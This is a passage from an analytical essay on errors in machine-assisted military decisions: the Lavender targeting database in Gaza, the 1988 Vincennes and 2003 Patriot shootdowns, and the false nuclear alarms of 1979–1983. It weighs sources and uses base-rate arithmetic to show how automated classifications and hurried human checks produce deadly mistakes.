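B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The army assumed the military wings had no women, so a woman's name meant the machine had probably made a mistake. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen the person.

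The voice was evidence independent of Lavender's score, but it could only indicate whether the person was male, so half the population would pass the check. It would miss every civilian man who had been wrongly labelled. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 wrong names belonged to women and the check caught them all. The remaining list of 9,800 would still include 800 wrong names, or about 8%.

At 20 seconds each, one person can get through 10,000 names in about 56 hours. At an hour each, the same list would take fifty analysts 25 eight-hour days. Properly examining a list of that size was possible, but not at the pace the army wanted. One source defended the choice, telling Abraham that it made sense to spend an officer's time on a senior commander, but that for a junior militant the army had to accept the machine's margin of error.

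B. also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That may be a fair comparison between two ways of choosing names, since angry people do make bad judgements, but it doesn't justify skipping the examination afterwards. An analyst could have used the software's ranking to decide whom to investigate, which is what the military says its analysts do.

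### A second error: the wrong home

Even a correct name could lead to a strike on the wrong house. Abraham reports that the target was sometimes not inside when the bomb fell, because officers had not verified his location in real time. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but it did not confirm the tool's technical details. The organisation argues that phone location is too imprecise for such strikes and that people in a war often change phones.

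Suppose, again for illustration, that the location is wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the label. Of 10,000 strikes, 7,200 would then hit a house with a militant inside (0.9 × 0.8). In the other 2,800, the person, the place or both would be wrong. Even with perfect labels, 2,000 strikes would hit a house without the target inside.

But the two errors are not always independent. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The phone's history then produces a high score, the voice on it is male, and the tracking program follows it to the new owner's home. All of these stages depend on an outdated record of who owns the phone, even though each seems to confirm the previous one.

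The estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill could also be based on old data. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. Its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

### The Israeli military's denial

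The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), a statement to the Guardian, it said that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and is not a list of people it may attack. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

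In a longer explanation, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The military also says that it regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data, that an entry in the system can never be the sole basis for an attack, and that such tools make errors less likely.

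If officers followed these rules, a wrong score would have to get past an analyst who had looked at the underlying intelligence. That would be a much stronger check than listening for a male voice. The rules and the officers' accounts can both be genuine, since a written procedure doesn't show how people applied it in October 2023. Part of the denial also addresses a claim the officers did not make, that software chose targets autonomously. They said humans approved the names but hardly examined them.

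The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts membership, and the evidence favours the officers. In his lecture before the war, the Unit 8200 official said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems later told the Washington Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, according to The Jerusalem Post.

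The evidence for the 20-second check is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officers who each saw only part of the work. They also disagree on dates. One told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two, but others said the army approved automatic use of the lists at about that time and added tens of thousands of names a few weeks later. If the first officer is right, the period of automatic use may have been very short. The 37,000 names were potential targets, and nobody has published how many the army attacked.

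### New accounts and analyses since 2024

The Washington Post investigation also revealed a dispute among senior Israeli officers over the quality of intelligence from AI and whether people examined it closely enough. An internal audit had found that software for scanning conversations could not distinguish "watermelon" as a code word for a bomb from the fruit. The military replied that its tools had made the human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

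In June 2026 the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about the paper, they explain the scoring as positive-unlabelled learning and argue that using it leads to systematic violations of international law. Their description of the data relies on earlier journalism, so their work adds a legal and technical argument but little new evidence of what happened.

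The documentary *NAZA* premiered in Venice in September 2026 and draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that in many cases the target was not in the house. This supports the earlier account of location errors but isn't fully independent of it, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation and the directors had already published some of the testimonies as articles. In *The Real “NAZA”*, a critique for the media-monitoring group HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the film of misleading editing and unsubstantiated allegations.

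Abraham and Szor also dispute that these deaths were errors. They argue that the army killed civilians intentionally and that the presence of a target in the house was incidental. If so, better labels would have saved far fewer people than the calculations above suggest, because the army would have found other reasons to bomb. The military says it directs strikes only at military targets. Whatever its leaders intended, the officers' accounts of lowered thresholds and high limits on civilian deaths suggest that the army knowingly accepted many wrong names, a decision that correcting the training data would not have changed.

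## Aircraft shot down by mistake: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on a name could have taken longer, because that person was not about to attack him. Air defence crews often can't wait, because an approaching aircraft may be able to hit them within minutes. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, after their computers had classified the aircraft as missiles. All these systems followed fixed rules that people had programmed, and none used AI in today's sense.

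### Seven minutes from take-off to impact

The fullest account of the Vincennes incident is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded the radar tracks second by second and most of the crew's button presses. The report is the US military's account of its own mistake, and Fogarty did not have the airliner's flight recorder. But the tapes' record of the airliner's height and identification signal matched what witnesses on another ship reported and contradicted much of what the Vincennes crew remembered.

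The United States was escorting oil tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 left for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. When the aircraft appeared on radar, an operator on the ship checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late, so the timetable showed no departure at that time.

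| Time (UTC) | Airliner's position in the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military signal and an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
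| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began reporting to the captain that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched the first of two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire, and he was also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks. One operator pressed the button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, because the officer who had to authorise it kept getting the sequence wrong.

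### A signal from another aircraft

Military forces identify aircraft using "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A radar station sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is for military aircraft only. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missile hit. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could reply in Mode II.

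At 06:50, however, an operator reported a Mode II response with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. According to Fogarty, the operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the area his separate IFF readout was querying stayed over the airport until he moved it by hand. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have responded. The operator probably received a real signal and attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

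Another crew member queried the airliner again and received only Mode III. This was the right answer, but nobody withdrew the F-14 report. A third operator had meanwhile typed "F-14" next to the airliner on the large screen that the senior officers were watching. That label stayed on the screen after the Mode II signal, which had appeared only once or twice, was gone.

### The reported descent

The airliner climbed steadily until the missile hit it, but in the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, he heard that it was descending towards his ship. The large screens could not show altitude, so anyone who wanted it had to check a small console readout. The petty officer who coordinated tactical information reported a descent at every gap on the voice circuit, eventually shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the readout in front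 of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

Three other crew members supported the petty officer's report. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and pointed out that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard the report on the same circuit, their agreement was not additional evidence that it was correct.

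Crew members in the same room had the correct altitude. They took it from the ship's data for their radio warnings, which gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. The ship's data link also sent the correct, rising altitude to other ships.

Navy medical officers suggested that the petty officer's mind had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer had read out the distance, which really was falling, and his listeners had taken the numbers for altitude.

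Rogers blamed a reassigned track number. Each aircraft on the network linking the ships had a four-digit number, and the Vincennes first gave the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, so the computer correctly combined the two records under 4131 and dropped the old number. At 06:51 a British warship began using 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft about 110 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered 4474 after that would have seen the strike aircraft's height and speed instead of the airliner's.

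Fogarty concluded that no track mix-up occurred on the network, because the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That rules out one kind of computer error, but a person could still have typed the old number. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) compared the tapes with the crew's recollections and supported Rogers. Dotterway argued that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

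The tapes offer some support for this view. At 06:52 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although its own data showed about 380. The similarity is suggestive, but five seconds at one console can't explain every report of a descent. The tapes didn't record what Rogers and his two senior advisers had called up on their consoles, so the question may never be settled.

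### Did Aegis label the airliner a fighter?

The official report shows that people applied both of the airliner's wrong labels, "assumed enemy" and F-14, the first under a standing order that covered all aircraft from Iran. Some accounts say the Aegis system itself identified the airliner as an F-14, and in 1988 Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described the Navy's worry about how such a complex network of radar and computers could have made this mistake. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. It could automatically label some unknown aircraft "assumed enemy", but only above 55,000 feet and at speeds of at least 1,150 knots. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

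The equipment recorded the right data but still contributed to the mistake by making some of it easy to misread or overlook. The IFF query area did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large screens did not show altitude. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into changing both.

The crew's version also reached Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor. The ship had reported a speed of 445 knots, about 512 miles per hour, so Crowe was probably repeating its error. The ship had also reported an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that one crew member remembered that figure from about half a minute after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

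### How the expectation of attack changed the evidence

The Vincennes crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Commanders had warned of a possible Iranian attack over the American holiday weekend, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas eight days before the shootdown. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American warship, the USS Stark.

People who already expect an attack can interpret almost any observation as consistent with one. The airliner emitted no radar signals that the ship could detect, but a fighter can fly with its radar off. It was inside a 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor, but three or four miles from the centre line. It used a civilian code, but an attacker might do the same as camouflage. Each of these explanations was possible, but together they left little evidence that could have shown the airliner was harmless.

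The lack of a reply to the warnings was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Ships arriving in the Gulf were briefed that, on the military distress frequency, "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so silence there couldn't help to tell the two apart. The Vincennes also sent warnings on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to it. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

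Experience in the Gulf may have strengthened the expectation. In the month before the incident, American ships there issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crew members who recalled these challenges would expect a military aircraft. But at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in a single week that July, and the ships had rarely needed to challenge one. Past challenges were therefore a poor guide to identifying an aircraft that the ship had recorded as "assumed enemy" simply because it came from Iran.

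The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship could have been an attacker even while climbing. Crist's view seems more convincing. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because he lacked electronic evidence of an attack, so he was evidently still weighing the reports he received.

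An officer on the Vincennes suggested aloud that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the suggestion. The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, decided that the aircraft was no threat. He later concluded that it had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. He judged the situation better than Rogers did, but his decision was also easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

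### The Tornado classified as a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Such a missile would have targeted the battery's own radar, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

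The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The Patriot software classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an IFF query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's normal descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have.

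The identification signal should have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft carried an encrypted form of IFF called Mode 4, and the battery's equipment for querying it was working, but the Tornado did not respond. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF only if they had known that theirs had failed.

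A simpler identification mode, Mode 1, was also in use, but the battery had not loaded its codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though Mode 1 would not have saved this aircraft if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The Tornado's missing answer also counted twice. It was one of the reasons the software classified the aircraft as a missile, and it was then the result of the query that might have corrected that classification. Because a real missile would not have answered either, the crew could have seen two pieces of evidence for a missile, but both came from the same faulty transponder.

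An independent check would have needed other information, such as a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The battery lacked that picture and could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with better information the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

Waiting would probably have worked too, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it. But a delay could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile, and they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

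### The F/A-18 and the false missile track

In April a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. According to its public summary, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as an attacking ballistic missile.

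The shootdown of the F/A-18 therefore began with a false track, a computer record of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The public summary doesn't explain how the software produced it, and the full report is classified. According to the board, such a track could go uncorrected because a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably share their tracks or work out which ones referred to the same object.

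The wrong label also changed what the battery was supposed to do. In this war, the Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. Both planes became targets because the software had classified each as one of these two types of missile.

The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. When an IFF system is unreliable, an aircraft's failure to reply is weak evidence that it is an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in that time. If, for illustration, IFF failed on 1% of the sorties, friendly aircraft would have failed to reply on about 410 flights.

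Even a very low error rate could produce a few disasters at that scale. If each of about 60 Patriot units had observed every sortie, they would have made some 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft, and two mistaken shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one per million. Yet two of the eleven engagements that the board describes were mistakes, so, as with Lavender's list, errors made up a much larger share of what the system selected than of what it observed.

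Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar in response. The battery had mislabeled the fighter, which gave the pilot a misleading warning.

### Opposite errors under the same expectation

The Vincennes crew disregarded correct data from a machine, while the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from one. A rule to trust the computer might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, so it makes sense that the two inquiries recommended different remedies. Fogarty called for better displays and closer attention to the data, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over a largely automatic system.

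The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence besides the computer's output that could have shown the computer was wrong. The shootdown is therefore not a clear case of automation bias, which researchers have since studied in controlled experiments. The crew acted on an error the computer had already made. On the Vincennes, crew members introduced a new error when they reported that the aircraft was descending, even though their consoles showed its correct altitude.

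Both crews expected an attack. On the Vincennes, this expectation changed how people interpreted an aircraft they were watching. For the Patriots, engineers and commanders had built it into the software, the rules for firing and the training before the aircraft appeared, so even a calm crew that followed every instruction could shoot down a friendly aircraft.

More time would therefore have helped the two crews differently. The Patriot computer would probably have corrected itself if the crew had waited. Rogers waited for more than a minute after the aircraft passed the 20-mile point. The aircraft climbed more than 2,000 feet in that time, but his crew told him it was descending.

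## False nuclear attack warnings from 1979 to 1983, and AI in early warning today

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles also have only minutes to decide, but unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, they usually have a second source of evidence. In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on live American warning screens. In June 1980, a faulty circuit put false missile counts into American warning messages. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported launches that were probably sunlight reflected off clouds. People recognised each false alarm within minutes. None of these systems used AI in today's sense.

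### Why two kinds of sensor should agree

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars to then track the missile itself. In their Senate investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this combination "dual phenomenology" and describe it as a critical feature of the design.

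The rule is useful because something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have detected no launch. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but a radar would detect no missile.

However, waiting for the second sensor takes time. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needs about 30 minutes to reach its target. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the early-warning radars about 15. An officer who waits for the radars therefore loses roughly half of the warning time. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time.

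The sensor data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of coastal radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers at SAC could compare NORAD's conclusions with the original sensor data. But the radars that would track ICBMs reported only to NORAD.

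When the data was ambiguous, the posts held a conference call. A missile display conference involved duty officers, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have included the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, on possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences followed, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

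### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a posting by the National Security Archive. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

NORAD's operators could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began the alert procedure, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman ICBM crews received a preliminary warning, while Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that no nuclear forces had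 gone on higher alert. Both accounts may be right, because the crews could have received a warning without being ordered to a higher alert.

Brown's memo, published with Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, describes the evidence that stopped the alarm. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to an Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD made its formal assessment after eight.

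NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact failure, which could have been a human error, a computer error or both. Newspapers, however, reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

Brown assured Carter that the military had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating first. But the following March, test data was mistaken for real data twice more, by other routes. On 5 March, the computer at a radar site not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test.

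No forces reacted to either error. According to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open voice line. The notice gave them evidence from outside the data about whether the data was real. But it might also have made them slow to believe a real attack during those hours.

NORAD later moved its testing to a separate $16 million facility. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that this type of false alarm should not happen again because nobody was testing on the live system any more.

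The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official and did not tell his superiors. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to hit.

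### The faulty circuit of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty integrated circuit worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, which set off a false alarm.

At 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no attack on their own screens. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, but it soon showed ICBMs, and the Pentagon's display began to show submarine-launched missiles.

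Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the command centres had recognised the error within two or three minutes. Direct sensor data showed no missiles. The numbers also fit no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between centres, which would not happen if all the centres were seeing the same attack.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed the alarm was false.

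NORAD tried to find the fault by running the same equipment in the same configuration, still connected to the other posts. On 6 June the error came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but a White House memo written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the response below that level.

The sensors and NORAD's main computer had been right throughout. The error arose in the equipment that turned their results into messages, and NORAD could not see the messages it was sending. NORAD therefore added a display of its outgoing messages and a program to compare them with the original data. It also changed the line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data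 before alerting the crews.

The best-known story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoirs that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning in November 1979. His military assistant, William Odom, told him that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The hour and the repeated 2s in the missile counts fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, and Odom listened in on the conference call that night.

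### The reported launches of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Tensions were already high, as the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

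*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what the satellite probably detected. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally helped it avoid reflected sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite like mirrors. This explanation is an informed guess, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

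The alarm went automatically to the early-warning army's command centre and apparently on to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also look at the picture from the satellite, which did not confirm a launch. The picture could reveal a software error, but it was not a fully independent check because it came from the same satellite.

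Petrov reported the alarm as false less than five minutes after it began, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and had flaws.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) adds that ground radars showed nothing, but this probably could not have helped Petrov much in the first five minutes. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so the radars could not have detected even a real missile for about the first 15 minutes, and Petrov had to decide before then.

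The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. A cloud can't reflect the sun straight at both satellites at once, so comparing them provided an earlier cross-check than radar, at least for false alarms caused by reflections.

### How a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm

Petrov's judgement depended partly on how likely he thought an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one period out of 1,000, where a period might be a night. If p is the probability of an attack in that period, the probability that an alarm is real is

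0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

In calm times, p might be one in a million. In a billion such periods, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about a million false alarms, so about 0.1% of alarms would be real. If a crisis raises p to one in 1,000 and the system's accuracy stays the same, it would detect 990,000 attacks and raise 999,000 false alarms in the same number of periods, so about 50% of alarms would be real.

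The calculation can include a second sensor. The table assumes that this sensor has the same error rates as the first, makes its errors independently, and has had enough time to detect a missile.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | First sensor alone | Second sensor agrees | Second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49.5% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
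| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

In calm times, even when two sensors both report an attack, the chance that it is real is only about 50%. In a severe crisis, if one sensor reports an attack and the second does not, the chance of an attack is still 9%, which a commander might find too high to ignore. Requiring two sensors to agree helps in both situations, but it can't replace judgement about the political situation.

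That judgement may be wrong, for instance if each side's precautions alarm the other. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might put their own on alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### Working checks or good luck

After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. Bomber crews had started their engines so that the aircraft could escape an attack, but attacking the Soviet Union would have required many further decisions.

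The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the 1979 false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed by what he called complacency about false alerts. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. He also argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the design of the command system was at fault.

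For the two American alarms, the evidence mostly supports Brown. Officers did not need luck to see that the satellites and radars showed no attack. They would have had the same data in a crisis, but they might have used it differently. The table shows that with p at one in 100, a second sensor that detected nothing would not have ruled out an attack, and commanders might have launched bombers while they checked.

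The American errors were also easy for these checks to catch, because the errors entered after the sensors. The 1983 error entered at a sensor, so catching it depended more on a calm reading of the situation. Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack would have failed if the clouds had produced two hundred false launches.

However, the Soviet Union had other safeguards. Podvig argues that the danger in 1983 is "somewhat exaggerated", because Soviet commanders did not plan to launch on a warning alone. At most, they would have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order technically possible, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's assessment carries some weight because he was one of three writers who had called the incident "all but disastrous" in 2000. But it relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because hardly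 any Soviet documents about such accidents are available.

A safe record over a short period is also weak evidence against small risks. If each of the 147 American evaluations of possible threats had carried a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely would have been about 5%, so the risk was probably below 2%. But at nearly a hundred evaluations a year, a risk of 0.1% each would still mean about one disaster a decade, and eighteen safe months are too few to rule that out.

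False alarms may have improved safety by teaching people to doubt the equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, staff at all but one recognised the mistake and did not carry out the order. But Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy tracing stray data might mishandle a real attack that followed.

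### Where AI could enter the warning chain

The US is modernising its nuclear command and communication systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Brown also used the word "semi-automated" in 1980. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) states that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safety and security frameworks. It calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

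Better processing could prevent some false alarms. A model trained on years of satellite data might well recognise the reflections that Soviet software misidentified as missile launches in 1983. But nobody has data from a large-scale nuclear attack, so developers would have to use missile tests and simulations. They could measure how often the model raises a false alarm in peacetime, but not how often it would detect an attack.

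Even if AI made false alarms much rarer, most alarms could still be false. Suppose it reduces the false alarms in the earlier example a hundredfold, to one period in 100,000. With a prior chance of attack of one in a million, about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. But officers would see alarms so rarely that they might lose the habit of doubt that helped Petrov and the missile command centres.

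As with the target database at Minab, AI verification would help only if the software used separate evidence. If software merges satellite and radar data into a single confidence score, officers could also miss disagreements between the sensors, like those that exposed both American alarms as false.

### Misleading a leader or launching a weapon

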